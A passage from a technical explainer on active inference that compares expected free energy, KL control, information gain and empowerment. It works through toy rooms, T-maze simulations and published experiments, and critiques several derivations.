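The noisy room ranks first under KL control because its even spread of outcomes is closer to the preference distribution than a guaranteed outcome 1 is. Its rank under expected free energy depends on how the designer models the noise. If the random outcome is modeled as observation noise, the room has an ambiguity of 1.39 and ranks last. If it is modeled as a hidden state that the agent then sees clearly, the ambiguity disappears, G falls to 0.11, and the room ranks first of the four. Expected free energy therefore inherits the noisy-television problem from information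 gain.

### Preferences over outcomes and over states

Friston and colleagues often measure risk over hidden states instead of observations, as D(Q(s|π) ‖ T(s)), and keep the same ambiguity term. Champion, Bowman and colleagues prove in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that this version is in general only an upper bound on the one that uses observations. The two are equal when every observation identifies its state.

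Champion and colleagues leave open whether the difference affects behaviour, but it does in the sign room. Suppose that the hidden state consists of the outcome and the fact on the sign, and that the agent has no preference about the fact. The predicted fact is 50:50, which matches the agent's lack of preference, and the state determines what the agent will observe. The state version therefore gives the room a G of 1.74, subtracting nothing for the information. The sign regains its value if the designer models the absence of a sign as a random yes-or-no reading, because this adds 0.69 of ambiguity to every other room.

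Preferences over states and over observations can also contradict each other. In an example from Champion and colleagues, there are two states, and each produces its matching observation 60% of the time. A designer wants the first observation 80% of the time. No distribution over states can achieve this, because an agent that was always in the first state would still get the first observation only 60% of the time. Solving for the preferred states gives impossible probabilities of 2 and −1. Agents with either kind of preference work well, but a designer can't always translate one kind into the other or assume that a result for one version holds for the other.

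### Novelty: information about the rules

So far the agent has been uncertain only about hidden states. If it is also unsure about the parameters θ of its model, another information gain enters:

G(π) = −E[ln T(o)] − (information gain about states) − (information gain about θ)

Friston and colleagues call information gain about states "salience" and information gain about parameters "novelty". *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) adds information gain about model structure, so that an agent unsure which of several structures is correct chooses actions whose results would rule some of them out.

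Novelty solves the problem empowerment had in the unfamiliar hall, where the agent doesn't know how the four buttons are wired. Its first press could give any outcome, so the expected log preference is −1.49, the same as in the noisy room. But the press also yields 1.39 nats of information about the wiring. This lowers G to 0.11, so the agent prefers this hall to the cell.

Suppose the first press gives outcome 1. Pressing the same button again has a G of 0.74. An untried button will certainly give a worse outcome, which adds 1.74 to G, but it would also supply 1.10 nats of information, which brings G down to 0.64. An agent that looks one press ahead therefore tries one more button. After that, the next untried button offers 0.69 nats and has a G of 1.05, so the agent returns to the first button and stays with it. It stops exploring before it has learned the whole wiring because the remaining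 information would lower G by less than the preferred outcome does.

### The T-maze

The standard demonstration of this shift is a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. In the version by Friston and colleagues, the rat starts in the centre. One side arm holds a reward and the other gives a shock. The bottom arm contains a cue that correctly shows which side has the reward 95% of the time. The rat makes two moves per trial for 32 trials and remembers what it has learned about the likely side between trials. After the first couple of trials, the reward is always on the left. The reward adds 2 to the log preference and the shock subtracts 2.

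Friston and colleagues compared agents that looked one or two moves ahead. They use "sophisticated inference" to mean planning that accounts for how the agent's beliefs will change. For each action, the agent considers each possible observation, updates its beliefs as if it had made that observation, and works out what it would do next. An action's score is its own risk and ambiguity plus the average expected free energy of the actions that would follow. To keep the search manageable, the agent drops any branch with a probability below 1/16.

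| Agent | Ordinary cue | Cue with a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves ahead | Consults the cue, then goes straight to the reward from trial 16 | Switches at trial 12 |
| One move ahead | Consults the cue with less confidence, switches at trial 10 | Never leaves the centre |
| One move ahead, no information term | Sometimes stays in the centre and learns nothing | Not run |

Without the information term, the centre and the cue were equally attractive. The rat found the cue only by chance and lost some trials because it visited neither side arm. It eventually learned to go left, though with fairly low confidence.

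A small calculation shows why the rat stops consulting the cue without anyone changing a weight. The table compares the information in the cue with the expected log preference for going straight to the left arm, relative to an empty location. (It leaves out the information the rat would get from entering the arm.)

| Belief that the left arm has the reward | Information from the cue | Expected log preference for going left |
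|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 1.96 |

As the rat becomes more certain, the cue provides less information and going left looks better. If the reward later moved and the rat became uncertain again, the cue would regain its value. A designer who instead added a fixed bonus for visiting the cue would have to lower the bonus by hand, on a schedule that might not match how fast the rat learns.

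The one-step rat switches earlier because it underestimates the cue's value, counting the 0.49 nats of information but not the benefit of acting on it. At even odds, a rat that reads the cue and follows it can expect a log preference of 1.8 on its second move, compared with 0 for guessing. The two-step rat counts both benefits, so it keeps returning to the cue for longer and accepts an unpleasant cue that stops the one-step rat altogether.

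This also limits what the comparison shows about the information term. Friston and colleagues removed the term only from an agent that looked one move ahead. They say the game confounds ordinary decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true of sequences fixed in advance, but not of the strategy "read the cue, then go where it points". A rat that planned two moves ahead could value the cue at 1.8 without an information term, because of the reward it leads to, or at 0.8 if the cue carried a penalty of 1. The experiment shows that the information term can make up for planning only one move ahead, but not that a rat needs the term if it plans far enough ahead.

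### Learning a maze while looking for its centre

Friston and colleagues also used an 8 × 8 grid in which some cells gave a mild shock, and tested planning and curiosity separately before combining them. In the planning test, the rat knew where the shocks were and preferred to be near the centre. With a horizon of three moves or fewer, it got stuck behind a barrier of shock cells close to the target, because every way out first made things worse. With a horizon of four, it found the shortest path, eight moves long. The search usually evaluated only several hundred of the roughly 10 billion possible paths at that horizon.

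To test curiosity, they removed the preference for the centre and the rat's knowledge of the shocks. Over 64 moves, the rat visited nearly every cell, because each cell lost its novelty once the rat had been there. Without the novelty term, the rat made one move, returned to its starting cell and stayed there.

Finally, they restored the preference for the centre but left the shocks unknown, and gave the rat five attempts of eight moves each. After four attempts, it had learned enough to plan and follow the shortest path. It explored mainly the cells around its route, leaving much of the maze unvisited. An agent driven by novelty alone would have learned more about the maze, but this one learned what it needed in half as many moves. These results all come from single runs in small mazes, with no random choice of action, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its reliability.

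### Does the information term follow from free energy?

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually add a curiosity bonus to the reward because it helps. Supporters of active inference have claimed an advantage because their information term seems to follow from a general principle. They usually argue that living systems act to minimise free energy, so a consistent agent must expect to choose plans that minimise it in the future, and that such plans minimise expected free energy.

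Millidge and colleagues dispute the last step. Variational free energy compares the agent's belief *after* an observation with its model. The natural way to extend it to the future, they argue, is to keep that belief and average over the observations the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = E[ ln Q(s|o,π) − ln T(o,s) ]

The definition of G has Q(s|π), the belief *before* the observation, in the place of Q(s|o,π). Subtracting one from the other leaves

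FEF(π) − G(π) = E[ ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π) ] = information gain

Expected free energy, G, is therefore the free energy of the future minus the information gain. On this account, the drive for information comes from the definition of G rather than from extending free energy to the future.

Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. They split T(o,s) into a preferred likelihood, T(o|s), and the agent's prediction of the state. Information gain then appears as a penalty, as complexity does in variational free energy. This result depends on the split. With T(o,s) = T(o) Q(s|o,π), the form that led to the two decompositions of G, the beliefs about states cancel and only −E[ln T(o)] remains. The sign room then scores 1.74, with no reward or penalty for the information. The weaker conclusion, that the information is not rewarded, holds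 for both splits and is enough for their main argument.

They propose another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it wants:

FEEF(π) = D( Q(o,s|π) ‖ T(o,s) )

This quantity has a simple meaning and does contain the information gain. It equals G without the ambiguity term, which leaves only the risk over outcomes. Millidge and colleagues describe the difference as an additional push to explore states where the agent is less certain what it will observe. Among the four rooms, that push leads the agent to the noisy room, which scores 0.11, even though it learns nothing there. The more principled starting point therefore brings back an attraction to noise that expected free energy avoids when the designer labels the noise as ambiguity.

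Millidge and colleagues note that none of this is an objection to using expected free energy. Champion and colleagues report that researchers in the field now recognise the two free energies as very different, and credit Millidge and colleagues as among the first to point this out. Champion and colleagues also find that the existing justification, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states, supports only the version with risk over states. The version that equals expected log preference plus information gain has no rigorous derivation of its own.

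Friston and colleagues start instead from the long-run behaviour of systems that settle into a preferred distribution, and derive a family of scores, risk + β × ambiguity. Here β is the uncertainty about which plan led to the final state, divided by the uncertainty about what the agent observes in that state. Setting β = 1 gives expected free energy, and β = 0 gives KL control. The derivation therefore gives expected free energy only under the further assumption that the system's two uncertainties are equal.

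### Epistemic priors

A more recent reply changes the model instead of the objective. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, keep ordinary variational free energy but multiply the agent's model by three extra factors, which they call epistemic priors:

- for each plan, exp(entropy of the states it is expected to lead to)
- for each state, exp(−expected entropy of the observations there)
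- for each pair of state and observation, exp(information gain about the parameters)

They prove that the variational free energy of this enlarged model is

F = E[G(π)] + complexity + constant

where the average is over the agent's beliefs about which plan to follow. Minimising ordinary free energy then favours plans with a low G, balanced against the cost of changing beliefs, and the agent can use the same kind of calculation for perception and for planning.

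The proof is correct, but it does not show that curiosity follows from free energy. Free energy contains minus the logarithm of the model, so multiplying the model by exp(X) subtracts X from the free energy. A designer could add a preference for any measurable quantity this way. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to produce expected free energy. These priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs the agent is still calculating, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed beforehand. The agent has to find beliefs consistent with the priors those beliefs produce. In the published tests, standard optimisation found such beliefs reliably.

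The practical results are stronger than the philosophical one. Nuijten and colleagues compared five planners in three environments. In their T-maze, the rat could move only between neighbouring locations. In the Reactivity Maze, the agent could take a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1 at a goal whose position it could learn only from a cue. After it visited the cue, its next move took it to a random place, so it had to adapt its route. In DoorKey, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal while seeing only the 3 × 3 squares around it. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the right goal.

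| Planner | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Free energy with preferences only | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| The same, corrected for luck the agent can't control | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | Could not run |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | 100% | 61% | Could not run |

The planner with only preferences has a known tendency to plan as if chance events will turn out in its favour. The correction removes this optimism without giving the agent a reason to seek information. In DoorKey the correction was enough, because the agent came across the key and door while moving around. Adding epistemic priors didn't raise the success rate, and the agent with them took 31 steps on average, compared with 27 for the corrected planner.

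The last row of the table shows that an information term isn't sufficient either. A planner that scores fixed sequences of actions can't represent a plan to visit the cue and then choose a move based on where it lands, so it undervalues the cue. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested this in a slightly different version of the Reactivity Maze, with 100 attempts per method. The full method reached the goal in 98% of attempts, and sophisticated inference in 95%. They then kept the epistemic priors but prevented planned actions from depending on future states or on the goal's position. The agent still visited the cue every time, but its success rate fell to 1% because it couldn't plan to use the information.

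The evidence that the information term is necessary is weaker. In the same experiment, the corrected planner without epistemic priors never visited the cue and reached the goal 44% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed between the two possible positions. But its planned later actions could depend on the goal's true position even if the agent had not seen the cue, so visiting the cue had no use within the plan. If those actions could depend only on what the agent had observed, the planner would have a reason to visit the cue for the reward alone.

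## How the strength of preferences sets the amount of exploration

Expected free energy has no separate trade-off weight, but the temperature of the preference distribution plays the same part. If the preference distribution comes from a utility function *u* at temperature τ, its logarithm is u(o)/τ minus a constant. Putting this into the score of a plan and multiplying by τ gives

τ G(π) = −( E[u(o)] + τ × information gain ) + constant

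The plan with the lowest G therefore maximizes expected utility plus τ times information gain. One nat of information is worth τ units of utility, so lowering the temperature, which strengthens the preferences, makes information worth less.

For example, the agent gains 0.69 nats by reading the sign in the sign room, but gives up the 1 unit of utility it could have had in the cell. It chooses the cell at temperature 1 and reads the sign at temperatures above 1/0.69, or 1.44, although the sign and the utilities stay the same.

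Active inference has another temperature that is easy to confuse with this one. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) describes agents that choose plans with a probability proportional to exp(−γG). Because γ multiplies preference and information alike, it changes how often the agent picks a worse plan but not which plan scores best.

### The noisy room at two temperatures

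The effect of temperature is more surprising when the agent sees every outcome clearly, because the score then gives a plan credit for the entropy of its outcomes:

G = −E[ln T(o)] − H(predicted outcomes)

At temperature 1, the cell scores 0.744 nats. The noisy room scores 0.107, because its ln 4 nats of entropy cancel most of the penalty for worse outcomes. Lower scores are better, so the agent enters the noisy room and gets its preferred outcome one time in four, although the cell would guarantee it.

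| Plan | G at temperature 1 | G at temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell, or hall with button 1 | 0.744 | 0.053 |
| Noisy room | 0.107 | 1.667 |

At temperature τ = 0.25, the agent takes the cell. The noisy room has an expected utility of 0.25, which is 0.75 less than the cell's, but its noise is worth τ × ln 4 in units of utility. The choice switches when the noise is worth exactly 0.75, at τ = 0.75/ln 4, or about 0.54.

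An agent that maximised expected utility would choose the cell at every temperature. This agent chooses the noisy room at temperature 1 because it is matching a distribution. Its target is to get outcome 1 a little less than half the time. The cell produces outcome 1 every time, and the noisy room produces it too rarely, but the room's even spread is closer to the target. If the agent could press the hall's buttons at random with the preferred probabilities, it would match the target exactly and score 0. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of utility and control presses the buttons with these same probabilities when its bonus for control is 1 per nat. But a plan in active inference is a fixed sequence of actions, so the randomness has to come from the room.

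*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) derives the same result for networks of noisy binary units. With fully observed states, a network's expected free energy is lowest when its reliability equals the preferred reliability. If the preferred reliability is 0.9, a perfectly reliable unit scores 0.15 bits worse than one that fails a tenth of the time. If the network has no preference, pure noise scores best.

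A designer can prevent the gamble by lowering the temperature below 0.54 or, at any temperature, by modelling the room's noise as observation noise.

### Whether a common unit settles the weight

Some researchers argue that the weight isn't arbitrary, because both terms of expected free energy are in nats. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) make this case most carefully in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*. They prove that when an agent gives up reward to test a hidden fact and then commits to an answer, minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising reward plus information gain with a weight of exactly 1. They accept that expected free energy "does not eliminate the weight", but say that it derives the right value, so nobody has to tune it.

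The proof takes the size of the rewards as given, but the designer chooses it. In the Tiger problem, one of the paper's tests, an agent can listen, for a reward of −1, before it picks one of two doors. It receives +10 for the right door and −100 for the wrong one. One nat of information then counts as much as a tenth of a right answer. If the designer divided every reward by 100, a reward maximiser would behave as before, but one nat would count as much as ten right answers.

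Cooper and Velasquez tried weights from 0.01 to 200 on the information term. In their main test problems, a weight of 0.5 or 1 earned the most reward, and anything from 0.5 to 2 did about equally well. Four of the five problems in this comparison, including Tiger, give +10 for the best answer and subtract 0.5 or 1 for a test, so it is not surprising that one weight suits them. In a task about finding faults in a structure, a right answer earned 2 or 5. On the smaller version of this task, an agent with no information term earned more reward than the agent with a weight of 1 (−17.85 against −20.60), though it diagnosed fewer components correctly. On the larger version, a weight of 5 earned more reward and gave better accuracy than a weight of 1.

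The evidence least favourable to a weight of 1 comes from Cooper and Velasquez's own check on 100 randomly generated problems with varying penalties, test costs and test accuracy. That weight came close to the best achievable reward in 9% of the problems when the agent planned one step ahead, and in 32% when it planned three steps ahead. Cooper and Velasquez emphasise the improvement with longer planning, but even at three steps the supposedly correct weight was clearly wrong for about two-thirds of the problems. They also advise against it when the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the reward for a right one, because the agent then tests too much, and they suggest higher weights where accuracy matters more than reward.

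### One preference scale for four control tasks

Nuijten and de Vries (2026) state in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* that choosing the temperature is the same as choosing the weight of an exploration bonus. They test whether one temperature can work for several tasks when the agent has to learn everything about how its world works.

The agent starts with no data and an untrained neural network. Only the network's last layer represents uncertainty, so the agent can calculate with a formula how much it would learn from a movement. At every step it simulates 16 possible futures, each 40 steps long, adjusts its plan to lower their expected free energy, takes the first action and plans again. Every 100 steps it retrains the network on all the data it has collected.

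The four tasks are standard in control research. The agent has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, drive an underpowered car up a hill, swing the tip of a two-part pendulum (the acrobot) above a line, and swing up a pole attached to a moving cart. The reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, so it doesn't guide the agent when it is away from the goal. The preference at the goal is about 7 nats higher than elsewhere, and this scale is the same for all four tasks.

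Nuijten and de Vries compared this agent with a version that had no information terms and with three established learning methods. PETS plans with several learned models, MBPO uses learned models to train a policy, and SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy without a model. They also gave PETS a bonus for visiting places where its models' predictions differed, and picked the best bonus weight for each task. They ran each method ten times per task, with ten episodes per run. The table gives the average share of steps spent at the goal in the tenth episode.

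| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 75% | 38% | 21% | 89% |
| The same, no information terms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| PETS | 0% | 0% | 3% | 42% |
| PETS with tuned bonus | 27% | 33% | 13% | 42% |
| MBPO | 23% | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| SAC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Random actions | 3% | 32% | 3% | 5% |

The agent without information terms failed on three tasks that random actions sometimes solve. When the goal is further away than the agent can plan, every plan has the same expected preference, so the agent has no reason to choose one movement over another and stays near its starting position. On the acrobot, it had visited 0.2% of possible states by the tenth episode, compared with 17% for the full agent. On the cart-pole, however, random movements swing the light pole through the upright position in half the episodes, so an agent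 finds the goal without looking for it. Similarly, when Nuijten and de Vries replaced the sparse reward on the pendulum and the cart-pole with one that rises steadily towards the goal, the agent without information terms succeeded in every run.

The mountain car result is weaker than it looks in the table. Episodes of this task usually end when the car reaches the goal, but here they continued, and a car that passes the hilltop rolls to the edge of the track and stays there unless it drives back. A random driver therefore spends 32% of its steps at the goal. The full agent's share fell from 66% in the second episode to 38% in the tenth, because its preference peaked on the slope just below the hilltop and it tried to stop there. Nuijten and de Vries conclude only that the agent without information terms stops exploring on this task. That agent reached the goal in half of the runs during the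 first episode, while its model was still random, and never after the second episode.

They had also planned to count successful runs, but switched to the share of steps at the goal after seeing that random actions meet the success criterion in most acrobot episodes. The original counts lead to much the same conclusions, except that the advantage over PETS with a tuned bonus is no longer significant on the acrobot and becomes significant on the mountain car.

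To test how much the scale matters, they varied the temperature on three of the tasks, with six runs at each value. A temperature of 0 stands for the agent without information terms. The table leaves out the mountain car, where all six runs succeeded at every temperature above 0.

| Temperature | Pendulum: steps at goal | Successful runs | Cart-pole: steps at goal | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
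| 0 | 0% | 0 of 6 | 89% | 6 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 6 of 6 | 85% | 6 of 6 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 6 of 6 | 88% | 6 of 6 |
| 1 | 71% | 6 of 6 | 90% | 6 of 6 |
| 3 | 66% | 5 of 6 | 77% | 5 of 6 |
| 10 | 53% | 4 of 6 | 52% | 2 of 6 |

Above temperature 1, some agents kept exploring when they should have stayed at the goal. Below it, changing the temperature tenfold made no clear difference, but removing the information terms entirely made performance on the pendulum much worse. The sparse reward probably explains both results. Before the agent can foresee the goal, it prefers all plans equally, so any positive weight on information is enough to decide between them. Once it can foresee the goal, each step there is worth about 7 nats, whereas a movement in an unvisited part of the pendulum's range was worth only about 0.1 after the first episode. The two motives mostly acted at different times, so their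 relative weight hardly mattered. A reward that initially favoured a poor solution would be a harder test, because information would then have to outweigh a real difference in preference.

For PETS, by contrast, the best weight on the bonus was 0, 0.1, 1 or 10, depending on the task. This suggests that expected free energy is easier to tune, but the two methods differ in more than their weights, and Nuijten and de Vries didn't run PETS over the same range.

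They describe the work as a proof of concept and expect the best scale to change on larger problems, because information gain grows with the number of variables the agent observes while the preference does not. They also gave the agent its reward function, so it never had to learn what it preferred. The score counts the information in a region again for every step a plan spends there, although the agent would learn much less from a second visit than from the first. When they put walls close to the cart, no method succeeded in any of six runs, because the learned model couldn't represent a collision.

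### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

The temperature changes how sharply a preference favours the goal, but a designer can also choose which other states get some of the probability, and when. Torresan and colleagues compared four combinations of these choices on a 3 × 3 grid, where the agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one in four moves. The preference was either hard or soft, and a soft one spread the probability according to distance from the preferred square. That square either stayed at the final corner or moved one square per step along a route, which they call goal shaping. The agents saw their position but had to learn what each action did. Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes. Six of the 256 possible plans reached the goal.

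| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All agents reach the goal in every episode from the 8th onwards |
| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures after the 17th episode |
| Soft, no shaping | 15% of all steps at the goal |
| Hard, no shaping | 14.2% of all steps at the goal |

An agent can be at the goal for at most one of the five steps in an episode, so the last two figures cannot exceed 20%. The difference between them is too small to mean much, since each comes from ten agents.

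The shaped agents settled on a single route and learned little about what their actions did elsewhere, while the unshaped agents eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents would cope better if something blocked a route, but they didn't test this. Shaping also requires the designer to already know a good route, which leaves the agent little to discover.

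Around episode 50, the unshaped agents' success rate dropped sharply because they had begun to score some failing plans above the ones that worked. Torresan and colleagues attribute this to risk, which affects unfamiliar plans much as it affects the noisy room. When an agent has rarely tried a plan, its prediction of where the plan leads is spread over many squares, and such a prediction is closer to a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square is.

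This can lead the agent to reject a correct plan. Suppose the preference gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The risk of a move is then 4.61 nats if the agent is certain of standing on a wrong square, and 0.08 if it is certain of standing on the goal. A familiar plan that works spends its first three moves on wrong squares and arrives on the fourth, so its total risk is 13.9. An unfamiliar plan whose predictions are spread evenly over the grid has a risk of 1.91 at each move, or 7.6 in total. The agent therefore rates a plan it knows nothing about well above one that it knows will succeed. A much stronger preference for the goal would reverse this, but in this example each wrong square would need a probability below about one in seven million.

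Softening the preference by distance helps in a different way, by giving a known route some credit for squares near the goal. Shaping with hard preferences removes the problem, because the right plan matches the target at every move. The unshaped agents avoided complete failure partly because they added up the probabilities of all plans that began with the same action, instead of following the highest-scoring plan. The six good plans together often outweighed the bad ones.

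This attraction to unfamiliar plans adds to the exploration driven by the information terms in the formula. It was partly self-correcting, because agents that tried the unfamiliar plans learned where they led and rated some of them lower towards the end of the experiment. But the designer didn't ask for it, and its strength depends on both how sharp the preference is and how much the agent has left to learn.

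Even without shaping, stronger preferences can narrow what an agent learns. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) describes simulated agents that monitor their own bodily needs. Giving more weight to preferences about those needs made an agent visit fewer levels of need. Its learned model became slightly more accurate for the levels it visited, but less accurate on average across all levels, because it had almost no experience of the rest. In the 24 layouts where survival was hardest, the extra weight brought no measurable benefit.

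### Preferences learned from an expert

If a designer can't write down a good preference, the agent may be able to learn one. Shin and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from an expert to predict the expert's next observation from the current one, and used this prediction as the preference distribution. This works like goal shaping, except that the intermediate goals depend on where the agent is rather than on a timetable.

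The mountain car task shows the benefit of learning preferences from an expert. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must first back away from the goal to gain speed. A fixed preference for the goal penalises backing away, while a preference learned from an expert favours it. On average over 50 runs, agents with the fixed preference learned very little on this task, and they learned more slowly on the cart-pole than agents with the expert's preference.

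The information term made no significant difference in these experiments. On the cart-pole, agents without it even learned faster at first, which Shin and colleagues attribute to unstable estimates of information early in training. The term may also have added little because the expert had already done the exploring. An agent that prefers whatever an expert would see next is guided at every step, and Shin and colleagues also let most of their agents train directly on the expert's recordings. But such an agent has little reason to look for a solution the expert didn't use.

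### Preferences learned from the agent's own past

An agent can also come to prefer what it has already experienced. Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, call such a preference a "self-prior". Their simulated agent learns a probability distribution over its touch and other sensations, then acts to keep its sensations probable under that distribution. When the researchers put a sticker on its arm, the unusual feeling had a low probability, and the agent reached for the sticker with its other hand without being rewarded for it. Kim and colleagues want to explain similar behaviour in infants.

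A self-prior has the mathematical form of a preference, but it is an intrinsic motive by Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion because it depends on how familiar a sensation is, not on what the sensation stands for. Kim and colleagues also classify it this way. The balance between preference and information depends on how sharp the learned distribution is, which depends on how varied the agent's experience has been. Kim and colleagues say the two balance automatically because both are in nats, but sharing a unit does not determine their balance, just as it does not for a fixed preference.

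In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) studied how this balance develops over time. Their agents first learned a model of their world, which the researchers then froze. The agents received no reward and began with equal preferences for all states. After each episode, they added to a count for every state they had visited, and their preference for a state was roughly proportional to its count. They planned with expected free energy throughout, so they also sought information.

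The hall with unknown wiring shows when this process turns exploration into habit. Suppose the agent has pressed one button and knows its outcome, and that its preference for any outcome is proportional to 1 plus the number of times it has occurred. Pressing an untried button would still yield 1.10 nats of information. After *n* occurrences, the familiar outcome has an advantage of ln(1 + n) in log preference over each of the others. After one occurrence the advantage is only 0.69, so the agent tries another button. But if the other buttons are out of order until the familiar outcome has occurred three times, the advantage reaches 1.39, and the agent presses the same button again even though the others now work. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, so the agent never learns the rest of the wiring. In general, exploration becomes habit once the advantage of familiar states exceeds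 the information to be gained from unfamiliar ones.

Sajid and colleagues ran ten agents for 50 episodes on a grid of ice, holes and goals, and varied how often the map changed. They measured exploration by how much an agent's path differed between episodes.

| Map | Behaviour of agents that learned preferences over states |
|---|---|
| Never changes | Stay within a small patch and repeat their paths |
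| Changes every 20 steps | Explore the most, with long and varied paths |
| Changes at every step | Go straight to whichever of two favourite places is nearer |

On the fixed map, the agents' preferences sharpened as less remained to learn, and both changes favoured repetition. Occasional changes to the map gave the agents more to learn and spread the counts over more states, so exploration continued. The last row doesn't fit this account, because constant change should have kept giving the agents new information. Sajid and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to ignore the changes as noise.

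Erasing the learned preferences every five episodes also delayed habit formation. The agents kept exploring even on the fixed map, because no state could build up a large enough count. A designer who uses learned preferences therefore still controls the balance through the rate of learning and forgetting.

The agents often learned preferences that were of no use to anyone. When Sajid and colleagues had them learn preferences over types of tile, many came to prefer plain ice because it covered most of the map. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed still. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward function, a designer has no clear way to tell the agent what to do. They consider the method unsuitable for machines such as self-driving cars, unless someone supervises which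 preferences the agent acquires.

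## Whether active inference already contains empowerment

Friston and colleagues state in the appendix to *Sophisticated Inference* that empowerment "is a special case of active inference, when we can ignore risk", by which they mean that all plans are equally risky. If they are right, an agent without strong preferences gains empowerment by minimising free energy. Expected free energy has a term for information but none for control, yet a designer who wants such an agent to keep its options open would not need to add one.

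### The special-case argument

The argument has four steps.

1. The agent has a probability distribution over plans, Π, instead of a single plan. Its free energy is the average expected free energy of the plans minus the entropy of that distribution: F = E[G(π)] − H(Π).
2. G is risk (here measured over states) plus ambiguity, H(O|S). The argument multiplies the ambiguity by β, the ratio H(Π|S)/H(O|S) from the paper's long-run derivation. This leaves just H(Π|S), the uncertainty about which plan led to the final state.
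3. H(Π) − H(Π|S) is the mutual information between the plan and the state it leads to, so F = (average risk) − I(Π;S).
4. If every plan has the same risk, the average risk is constant and the agent can only lower F by raising I(Π;S). The largest value this can reach is the channel capacity from plans to states, which is empowerment.

The algebra is correct, but the second step changes the objective, because ordinary expected free energy has β = 1. When observations reveal the state exactly, the ambiguity is zero, so multiplying it by any factor cannot produce the 2 bits of uncertainty about which button an agent in the cell has pressed.

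The fourth step limits the claim to agents that have little need to combine two motives. In the hall, the four buttons are equally risky only if the agent likes all four outcomes equally.

Even without preferences, the result doesn't help an agent choose between rooms, because the average risk itself includes the mutual information:

average risk = D(Q(s)‖T(s)) + I(Π;S)

Here Q(s) is the distribution of states that all the plans produce together, and T(s) is the preferred distribution. Substituting this into the third step cancels the mutual information and leaves F = D(Q(s)‖T(s)). The free energy depends only on how closely these two distributions match, whether the agent or chance produced the match. If the agent has no preferences and presses buttons at random, the average risk and the mutual information are both 2 bits in the hall and both zero in the noisy room, so F is zero in both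 rooms.

Earlier in the same appendix, Friston and colleagues show that when an agent fully minimises their bound, its plans and outcomes become independent. They interpret this as a steady state, in which the final outcome no longer depends on where the agent started. The noisy room fits this description. Independence between plans and outcomes means zero empowerment, so this result also suggests that active inference does not already contain empowerment.

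### Information under a plan, and information about the plan

Information gain takes the plan as given, while empowerment concerns what the observation reveals about the choice of plan. For any distribution over plans, the two add up:

I(S;O) = I(Π;O) + I(S;O|Π)

The left side is all the information the observation gives about the state. The first term on the right equals empowerment when the agent uses the best mix of plans, and the second is the average information gain. If the designer models each outcome as a state that the agent sees clearly, the total is 2 bits in both the hall and the noisy room. This total is all empowerment in the hall but all information gain in the noisy room, because the outcome there shows which of four states occurred but gives no information about the button.

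The two drives can therefore oppose each other. When the agent sees states clearly, the information gain of a plan equals the randomness of its result, which empowerment subtracts. An agent with no preferences that minimises expected free energy chooses the noisy room, while one that maximises empowerment chooses the hall. Modelling the randomness as observation noise still doesn't make the first agent favour the hall, because the cell, the hall and the noisy room then tie.

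Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, makes the condition on the plan explicit by replacing the information term with a constraint. Given the agent's actions, the mutual information between future observations and the hidden states and parameters must be at least the entropy of the preference distribution. For one value of the constraint's multiplier, this gives the same solution as expected free energy. An agent that likes four outcomes equally would need 2 bits of mutual information, which the noisy room provides and the hall does not.

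### Kiefer's derivation

Kiefer starts from empowerment and rewrites it as a quantity resembling free energy. The derivation begins with

I(π;o) = H(π) − H(o|π)

This identity for mutual information is invalid, although it appears in both the preprint and the version published in the journal *Entropy*. Earlier in the article, Kiefer gives the two correct forms, H(π) − H(π|o) and H(o) − H(o|π). The equation above combines the first term of one with the second term of the other, so it is correct only when plans and outcomes have the same entropy. For an agent pressing buttons at random in the cell, it gives 2 bits, although the buttons do nothing. For an agent that always presses the same button in the noisy room, it gives −2 bits, but mutual information can't be negative.

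Kiefer then reverses the sign and splits the uncertainty about the outcome into two parts:

F = ambiguity + H(s|π) − H(π)

Kiefer treats the last two terms as the negative of the mutual information between plan and state, which repeats the first error. The split also leaves out H(s|o,π), the uncertainty about the state after the observation, so it is exact only if observations identify states. From this expression, Kiefer concludes that empowerment alone produces drives to reduce ambiguity and to gain control.

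Correcting both problems gives

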